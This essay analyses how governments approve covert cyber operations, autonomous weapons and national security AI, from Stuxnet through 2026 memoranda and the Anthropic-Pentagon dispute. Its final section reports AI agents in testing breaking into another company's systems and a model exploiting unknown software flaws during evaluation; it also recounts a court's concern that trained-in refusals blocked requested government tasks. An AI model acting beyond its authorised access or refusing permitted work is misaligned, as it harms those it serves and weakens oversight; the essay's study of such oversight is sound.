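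### Stuxnet, as reported

Stuxnet was malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged making it. The best-known account of who approved it is David Sanger's June 2012 article in the New York Times, which relied on unnamed current and former American, European and Israeli officials.

By Sanger's account, George W. Bush started the programme, code-named Olympic Games, in 2006. The first step was to map how the computers at the Natanz plant controlled its centrifuges. American and Israeli specialists then wrote destructive code, and the Americans tested it on replicas built with the help of centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Officials eventually laid the remains of a wrecked centrifuge on a table in the White House Situation Room. The first attacks on Natanz followed in 2008, and Iranian engineers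 blamed the failures on bad parts and their own mistakes. Bush urged Barack Obama to preserve the programme, and Obama authorised more attacks after taking office in 2009.

Testing the code on replicas was a good use of staging because it showed whether the code could break a centrifuge without an attack on Iran. But the tests could not show how the code would behave among the thousands of ordinary computers used by the plant's staff and contractors.

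In the summer of 2010 security companies found Stuxnet on computers far from Natanz. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error that had let it escape from the plant on an engineer's computer. Symantec, an American security company, traced the recorded infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the code may instead have spread before it reached the plant. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

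Obama reportedly asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down. They told him that it was unclear how much Iran knew and that the code was still causing damage, and he let the attacks continue. The decision was defensible, since stopping could not retrieve the copies that engineers around the world were already studying, although the advice that the attacks were working came from the people running them.

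| Source | Centrifuges affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security, December 2010 | About 1,000, replaced in late 2009 or early 2010 | International inspectors' counts; the cause is an inference |
| Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, November 2010 | "A limited number" | His own public statement |
| Sanger, June 2012 | Nearly 1,000 of 5,000, put out of action temporarily after the code's discovery | Unnamed officials |
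| Ivanka Barzashka, *RUSI Journal*, 2013 | No convincing evidence of a serious setback | Inspectors' data on machines and enriched uranium |

The two estimates of about 1,000 refer to different dates, so they do not confirm each other. The inspectors' counts suggest that the losses came in late 2009 or early 2010, before the code became public. If so, there is little independent evidence that Obama's decision to continue achieved anything. Natanz's centrifuges also broke down often without sabotage, and Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

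### What happens to unused capabilities

The New York Times reported in 2016, again from unnamed sources, that American officials had also prepared a much larger operation called Nitro Zeus. It would have disabled Iranian air defences, communications and parts of the power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. Preparing it involved putting code into Iranian networks. Officials shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of 2015. Iran had no way to check whether the Americans had removed the code, whereas an air force can let inspectors count its grounded aircraft.

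A tool kept at home carries a different risk, which is that others may obtain and use it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used one of them, EternalBlue, for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Within weeks of the tool's publication, WannaCry, an attack that the United States later attributed to North Korea, used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In June, NotPetya, an attack that the United States attributed to Russia, also used it and caused billions of dollars in damage.

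The NSA had been using EternalBlue to collect valuable intelligence. But whoever weighed that value against the risk of theft had badly misjudged one or the other, or had no reason to repeat the calculation as the years passed. A sunset clause would have forced the agency to justify keeping the flaw secret.

### The president's approval under PPD-20

Obama signed PPD-20 four months after Sanger's article appeared. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) revealed little because the directive was classified. The public could read the directive only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave a copy to the Guardian, which published it in June 2013.

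The directive required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant property damage, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. This was a good test because it was based on an operation's likely results, not its cost. However, the head of the agency proposing the operation decided whether it met the test.

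PPD-20 also covered standby capabilities. It required the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the CIA's director to draw up a plan, for the president's approval, identifying foreign systems against which the United States should "establish and maintain" offensive capabilities and proposing the circumstances in which it might use them. The directive stated that building a capability could take considerable time without existing access to the target. The president would thus approve a list of target systems, which is more than Kennedy's White House did for ZR/RIFLE. But he would not necessarily consider each intrusion into those systems. Existing procedures continued to govern operations under military orders, including "clandestine preparatory activities".

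The United States was also supposed to obtain the consent of any country where an attack was likely to have effects or whose computers it used, with exceptions for self-defence, approved military action and cases the president exempted. Officials had to consider the risks of retaliation, losing intelligence and setting an unwelcome precedent. In an emergency the defence secretary could act first to stop an imminent or continuing attack, but only with limited, non-lethal measures that were unlikely to have significant consequences. He then had to report to the president as soon as feasible.

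Covert action under the 1991 act stayed outside the directive, so it still needed a finding.

### Delegation and the 2019 act

In August 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a survey by an American privacy group, notes that the government never published NSPM-13. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, the Pentagon's general counsel described it as allowing the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations. Under such a delegation, the president approves a type of operation within set limits, and the secretary or a commander decides each case.

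The same month, Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2019 that clandestine military activity in cyberspace counts as traditional military activity. Such activity therefore needs no finding, even when the government intends to hide its role. The act covers operations outside any armed conflict and expressly includes "preparation of the environment", which in practice can mean gaining access to a network in case of war. Military lawyers had previously disagreed about how much of this work was exempt.

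Congress kept some oversight. A 2017 law requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, whereas covert action normally requires notice beforehand. Lawmakers struggled to find out what rules the Pentagon was following. Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, told MeriTalk that it had taken more than 17 months to see NSPM-13. After reading it, he was more confident that the necessary checks existed.

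| Route | Who approves | What one approval covers | When Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, under the 1991 act | President | A covert action | Normally before it starts |
| PPD-20, 2012 to 2018 | President, if the agency expected significant consequences | One operation, or guidance for similar ones | Under existing law; the directive added no report |
| NSPM-13, from 2018 | Defence secretary, within limits set by the president | Time-sensitive military operations | Within 48 hours after a sensitive operation |

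In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had been placing potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. Two unnamed officials believed that nobody had briefed Trump in any detail, and said the new law did not require a briefing. Other officials said they had hesitated to tell him because he might cancel the operation or discuss it with foreign officials. Trump denied the story. If the report was accurate, by delegating authority to save time Trump had also lost the chance to refuse one of the most dangerous forms of standby, the placement of potentially disruptive code in a nuclear power's infrastructure.

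Yahoo News reported in 2020, citing former officials, that the CIA had also gained more freedom under a finding Trump signed in 2018, which let it approve many of its own cyber operations against countries including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Such a finding would satisfy the law while recording little about any particular operation, much as the "worldwide" findings of the 1970s did.

### Speed against central review

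PPD-20's critics thought its elaborate consultation delayed operations unnecessarily, while its defenders valued it as a way to consider every possible repercussion of an attack, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. In the same 2019 report, the government's chief information security officer called the new process much quicker, but he was praising his own administration's policy and gave no details of the operations that had supposedly succeeded.

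Delay can make a cyber operation useless, because an opponent may repair the flaw that lets operators in, or finish its own attack, while committees are still meeting. In 2018 Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political propaganda. This reportedly happened around the day of the American midterm elections, so a decision a week later would have come too late. Trump later confirmed that he had authorised the operation.

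Central review is meant to catch problems that an operation would cause for people other than its operators. In 2016 the US military planned to disrupt Islamic State's online propaganda, some of which was stored on computers in allied countries. According to the Washington Post, the Pentagon argued with the State Department and the intelligence agencies over whether to warn those governments. Cyber Command could judge whether the operation would remove the videos, but the ambassador in Berlin would have to explain to Germany why Americans had interfered with computers there. An attack can also expose a way into a network that spies were using to collect information.

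Biden's administration considered giving other departments a larger role in these decisions. Representative Mike Gallagher objected in May 2022 that NSPM-13 gave the military the speed it needed to deter Russia and other opponents, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). In a statement in SC Media, he complained specifically of "interagency input in the midst of the execution phase". That is a fair objection to reopening a decision while operators are at work, but it does not apply to the months they spend gaining access. In November 2022, the news site CyberScoop reported that Biden was set to leave most of the Pentagon's authority in place.

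The case for speed is therefore strongest when the military must interrupt an attack or exploit an opening that will soon close. It is weak when the military wants to enter another country's power grid to prepare for a possible war. An intrusion meant to last for years can usually wait a few weeks for the president's decision, and a refusal is much more useful before the intrusion than after it.

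### The rules in late 2026

The second Trump administration has favoured more offensive operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the administration's March cyber strategy as treating cyberspace as a domain of conflict in which the United States must confront adversaries and, where necessary, punish them. A strategy sets goals but does not specify who must approve an operation.

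NSPM-13 still seems to be in force for military operations. In December 2025, four unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the White House planned to re-examine it (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025). Eight months later, a law firm's analysis, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, still used NSPM-13 as the point of comparison for approving military operations. This evidence is indirect, and the White House could amend a secret memorandum without outsiders noticing. The 2019 act's treatment of military cyber activity remains part of the U.S. Code.

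On 22 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered Cyber Command to help protect American elections from foreign interference. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* reports that the command was to use its "existing authorities", so the order did not create a new route to approval. The same day Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said the Pentagon was receiving far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could carry out (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). Her remarks suggest that a shortage of skilled people and usable access now limits the military at least as much as the approval process does. Army Cyber Command has begun giving some of the work to AI agents, with humans checking it (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

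The clearest published rules concern private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, created a programme under which vetted American firms can break into, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. A director from the Justice Department and another from the Department of Homeland Security must both review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. A company that finds it has exceeded the approval, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop and report immediately. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would lose if it broke its contract.

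The memorandum's sign-off procedure is much better than Bundy's failure to object in 1961, because it names the officials and requires a written decision on each operation. Its limits on what the directors can approve are looser than PPD-20's test for presidential approval. The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. An operation likely to cause serious economic harm or a diplomatic crisis could fall below that threshold, but PPD-20 would have sent it to the president. The memorandum does not name anyone who can approve the operations forbidden to the directors, though its classified annex may.

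Attribution is another weakness. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly directed by one unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Some states tolerate criminal hackers or hire them for particular jobs, so an American company could attack what it believes is a gang and disrupt an intelligence service. The memorandum also counts secret access as surveillance even when the information gathered will be used in a later attack, which repeats the ambiguity in PPD-20.

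The companies can propose operations and sign commercial agreements with the victims of cybercrime, so some will have a financial reason to find targets. The directors must send an annual report to two White House officials, but the memorandum requires no report to Congress. CSIS, a Washington research institute, warns in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the programme works. Many of those details are supposed to come in the operating procedures, for which Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) gives a deadline of 11 October.

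### Britain's National Cyber Force

In 2020 Britain announced its National Cyber Force, which combines people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the government's defence laboratory. In April 2023 the force published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, an unusually open statement of how a secret organisation intends to behave. It commits the force to accountable, precise and calibrated operations. This means legal authority and ministerial approval, careful targeting, and an assessment of how far the effects might spread and whether they could lead to escalation.

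The force concentrates on what it calls cognitive effect, which means changing opponents' behaviour by making them doubt their information or technology. Sometimes it does not want them to realise that anyone has interfered. Such operations may be less destructive than breaking equipment, but they can be risky against a state. A commander who no longer trusts his warning systems may become more cautious, or he may fear an attack that is not coming.

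The statement describes principles in more detail than decisions. It does not disclose which operations the force has carried out, how many ministers have refused, or how long the force keeps unused access. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether operations are calibrated. Where the force relies on a six-month authorisation under the Intelligence Services Act, ministers can reconsider at each renewal whether unused access is still worth keeping. Published descriptions of NSPM-13 mention no comparable time limit.

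### Secrets that everybody knows

Stuxnet is an example of what Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, two British scholars of intelligence, call implausible deniability. In *Grey Is the New Black* (2018), they argue that sponsors of covert action often expect others to guess who was responsible. A government may still gain from refusing to admit its role, because the target can play down the damage and avoid public pressure to retaliate, and the sponsor can make a threat without having to defend it openly.

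Iran's conduct fits this argument in part. Ahmadinejad played down the damage at Natanz, and Iran did not respond with a military strike. But American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacks on American banks that began in 2011, and many officials regarded those attacks as retaliation. Silence, the modest damage and Iran's fear of a war with the United States may each have helped to keep the conflict limited, but the public evidence is not enough to show how much each mattered.

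It is harder to know how much modern covert action works this way. Researchers study exposed operations, which are the most likely to look implausibly deniable. Sabotage that Iranian engineers still blame on faulty parts would not appear in the researchers' sample. Cormac and Aldrich have shown that an operation can still achieve its purpose after exposure, but they cannot establish that real secrecy has become rare.

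Their argument also implies that the case for secrecy differs before and after an attack. Operators still need to hide an access before they use it, because the target will close it once they are discovered. Once the target and most of the world attribute an attack to the same government, refusing to confirm it conceals little from the enemy. Silence may still help both sides avoid escalation, and according to Sanger, Obama worried that admitting to cyber attacks would help others justify theirs. But silence also prevents legislators from debating the decision in public and makes it difficult for a court to examine.

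Secrecy does too much harm when officials claim it indefinitely. A government could protect its methods and still tell the public, after a fixed number of years, which official approved an attack and under what authority. American authorities investigated the leak about Stuxnet. General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had reportedly helped to develop the operation, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with journalists. Obama pardoned him in January 2017.

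## Approval rules for autonomous weapons and government AI since 2012

Stuxnet found and damaged its targets without an operator choosing each centrifuge, so it was an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, would not have applied to it because the directive excludes cyber tools. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official at the time of the revision, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed them. The directive sets out an unusually detailed staged procedure for armed drones, missiles and ships. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them in operations.

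### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but every tank of a given model does not.

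The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how soon before the attack they must exercise that judgement. A commander might do so by choosing an area and a time limit hours before the weapon finds a target.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a 20-kilometre square for three hours, looks for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it recognises. Whether the drone needs senior review depends on how the Army intends to use it.

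| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a launcher and the drone homes in on it | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The drone finds and attacks launchers itself | Yes | Autonomous, with no exemption |
| The same, but an operator can call off an attack | Yes | Supervised, but not used for local defence |
| It protects a staffed base from a sudden drone attack, under supervision | No | Local defence against objects, not people |
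| It finds launchers itself but only jams their radios | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| It carries a camera and no weapon | No | Outside the directive |

Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles are exempt too. The defensive exemptions presumably exist because a crew facing dozens of incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot.

The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion covers much of the military's most important AI, since software that recommends targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers would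 have shared the work, but at that pace each might give a target less thought than a commander gives to the limits on one drone.

American forces also struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data, which does not establish that an AI tool chose the target. Stricter review of autonomous weapons would not have addressed outdated data or an AI tool's choice of target.

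### Approval to develop and approval to field

Three officials would review the launcher-hunting drone at each of two stages. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
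| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Equipment, tactics and training have demonstrated it |
| Control | The drone keeps to the intended area and time, or else stops or asks an operator; the plan accounts for risks to non-targets | Operators can understand its status and switch functions on and off |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors for new problems |
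| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can correct faults quickly |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the development review, the officials might ask what the drone would do if jamming made it lose track of its position, or if it found a launcher parked beside a hospital. By the fielding review, they should have test results. If the drone had mistaken one fuel lorry in 50 for a launcher, they could reject it, or the Army could offer a version in which an operator confirms each target. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so the officials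 would have to decide whether one lorry in 50 was acceptable.

Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, or a similar milestone in the largest programmes, so engineers can study the idea and build early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations. Once the drone passes the fielding review, a commander can send it into battle under the ordinary rules of engagement. By contrast, officials kept the A-12 ready but left its move to Okinawa and its flights for later decisions. Senior approval of each use would be impractical for a weapon that soldiers might use every day, but without it the last compulsory senior review may take place years before the war in which they use the weapon.

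The Army would need fresh approval at both stages if a software update or other change made the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures substantially different from those the officials had reviewed. The service that owns the weapon would normally be the first to judge whether a change was substantial. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice but does not have to. The CIA's director had similar discretion in 1963, when he decided which operations had changed enough to go back to the committee. One advantage of the Pentagon's rule over his is that department guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

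In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver. The waiver removes the need for senior review but leaves the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review in place. It has no expiry date, and the directive does not require anyone to notify Congress. The department could therefore field the drone in a crisis and keep using it for years without holding the senior review.

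### How often officials have used the procedure

There is no public count of the weapons that have gone through senior review, or of the waivers granted. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). An official declined to comment on the matter in 2023. A law passed in December 2024 requires the defence secretary to report periodically to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators may know more than the public.

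A count of zero could mean that the services had proposed no weapon that needed review, that they had designed around the requirement, or that they kept the reviews secret. The old procedure may also have deterred them. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision, which added a flow chart and the working group, made the process clear enough for officials to follow without imposing major new limits. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch objected to the lack of major change and judged the new directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

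### The 2024 framework and its repeal

In October 2024 Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, later numbered NSM-25. A companion framework set rules for military and intelligence agencies' use of AI, including many systems that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer somebody's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also prohibited them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

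For "high-impact" uses, such as identifying a person as a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by their biometrics, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and maintain human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in writing if following them would increase the risks or seriously impede critical operations. The agency's leadership and the president's national security adviser had to be told, but they were also part of the executive branch and might want the system in service just as much as the officer did.

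These rules are no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims that the Biden memorandum was outdated and burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it forbids their use for unlawful surveillance or censorship. But it does not list high-impact uses or repeat the nuclear restriction. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

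That criticism may prove too strong, because outsiders cannot tell which of the 2024 prohibitions have survived in another form until the government publishes the details. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and directed that it stay close to the guidance for civilian agencies, which has its own high-impact category and waivers. The memorandum also promised a classified annex. The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would settle part of the question by forbidding the military to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

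### An update due in September 2026

NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon could have issued a revision without announcing it, but a 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

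The Pentagon had already approved a revised targeting doctrine in April of that year without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees a change from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, but it does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for.

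The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human action once activated. It does not support a Pentagon official's assurance to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions while keeping their basic structure. An update could weaken the reviews without changing the review rules. If a new definition treated a type of vehicle as a specific target group, the launcher-hunting drone would count as semi-autonomous and need no review. Horowitz, who left the Pentagon after working on the 2023 revision, is less worried about the update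 because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law.

Other new rules favour speed. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The directive may already exempt these weapons from senior review if troops use them under supervision for local defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and requesters must alert Hegseth's office if they hear nothing within 30 days. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals. Written refusals and time limits are good practice, but an official who must justify a refusal in writing has a reason to approve a doubtful system unless approval requires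 an equally careful explanation.

Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's staff will recommend investments and develop a faster way to buy and test autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines by 2 December. If the directive's reviews continue, the approving officials will probably face a more powerful sponsor than a single service with one drone.

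### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let the military use its technology for a particular purpose. According to Anthropic's October 2026 court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

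The second ban was stricter than the government's rule. Using the launcher-hunting drone could be lawful if it passed both reviews, but Anthropic still would not allow Claude to control it. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions its forces could carry out.

Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations kept the company's models out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*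 (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the majority's reasoning. Some restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that was open about its product's limits.

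The majority's worry is serious for any system that has to work in combat, because a refusal built into a model could override a commander's approval at the moment of attack, when nobody has time to argue. This risk is also a reason to settle a supplier's limits before the military depends on its product. The judges disagreed about whether the law allowed the Pentagon to go beyond choosing another model and label the supplier a security risk.

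On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that a rehearing by the full court was likely because that court had reversed other rulings that favoured the executive.

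Meanwhile the government has tried to prevent similar disputes. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must personally report it to two White House officials within 30 days. Agencies may therefore need an exception to keep a supplier that insists on its own safeguards, whereas the 2024 framework required a waiver to use AI without certain safeguards.

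### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across the department, not only in weapons. It requires the ministry's main organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, and it sends riskier projects to more senior officials for approval. The British procedure relies more on grading projects by risk, whereas the first test under Directive 3000.09 is whether a weapon is autonomous. The British approach is better suited to software that recommends targets, because it can be dangerous without being a weapon.

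The central standard in JSP 936 is no more precise than the American one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the document as requiring "appropriate human oversight", while a related British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". An official could use either phrase to defend a system in which a person approves every target or one in which a person only watches.

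### Deeks's double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, examines how secrecy affects national security AI. National security agencies already work inside a black box, because outsiders cannot see most of what they do. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because even their designers cannot fully explain how they reach a particular result. Deeks argues that when agencies use these systems, it becomes harder to know whether the government is acting lawfully and competently, and to hold anyone responsible if it is not.

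If an agency uses AI to put a man on a watch list, a senator with a security clearance can ask why, but the official who answers may know only that the software gave the man a high score. An outside scientist might be able to find out whether the score was reliable, but the agency will not let her test the software.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI through a law partly modelled on the one for covert action, which would require high-level approval and reports to congressional committees. She also seeks stronger checks inside the executive branch and pressure from outsiders with some influence over it, such as technology companies and allied governments.

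One objection is that human decisions can be just as opaque. The Church Committee questioned Bissell and Bundy at length but could not establish what they had said to each other about assassination in 1961. Investigators could rerun a stored AI model on the same data, or test it on thousands of similar cases, if the agency had kept the right records and gave them access. This weakens the comparison between the two boxes. Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle, because it can keep outsiders from using even the evidence an AI system leaves behind.

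Horowitz's confidence in the military suggests another objection, that commanders have their own reasons to reject weapons they cannot trust. This is persuasive for a drone that might crash or attack its own side, but less so for a surveillance system whose mistakes affect people outside the agency using it.

The Anthropic dispute shows a weakness in relying on companies as a check. A supplier knows its model well and can refuse to sell it, but the government can turn to a competitor, and voters cannot remove the company's directors. Deeks's proposal for Congress avoids that problem, though the reports to Congress could be as vague as the broadest presidential findings. A useful report would identify the system, the permitted uses and the test results. The Senate's defence bill would provide some of this by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share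 details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

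## Whether staged approval suits advanced AI systems

Staged approval can control who uses a finished AI model, but it is less reliable while a developer is training and testing the model, and almost useless after somebody has stolen a copy. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons put the last senior review before fielding, on the assumption that a weapon does little harm until forces use it. In July 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

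The older cases suggest five conditions that a capability should meet if officials are to control it in steps.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| The stages are separable | Approving one step in effect approves the next | Officials could pay for the A-12 without letting it fly over Asia |
| Standby is inert | The capability does harm while it waits | William Harvey revived the plot against Castro from inside a standby project |
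| A step can be undone | A refusal comes too late to matter | Nobody could call back the NSA's hacking tools after the Shadow Brokers published them |
| Officials can see what they are approving | They approve something they do not understand | The Joint Chiefs said they had received the final Bay of Pigs plan only orally |
| There is time to decide | Events overtake the decision | Kennedy cancelled an air strike after the deadline for stopping the landing that needed it |

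### Dividing the work into stages

The best evidence that AI work can proceed in stages comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to sell the model but withhold its most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary customers. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by other defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

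A developer can also stop partway through training. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back one large run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before such runs could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would require that argument long before deployment, while the developer could still change the model easily.

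Training does not add abilities one at a time. Lockheed's engineers knew they were building a spy plane, whereas a developer may train a model to write better software and discover afterwards how good it has become at attacking software. An official cannot approve the first ability and refuse the second. Testing an ability can also mean using it. During one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in a program, and the company had to start reporting them to the program's maintainers.

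Release and access therefore make better checkpoints than individual abilities. A checkpoint during training is still worth having if somebody has decided beforehand which test results would stop the run. Otherwise the developer will judge the results after spending most of the money, as the 40 Committee did with the second Glomar mission.

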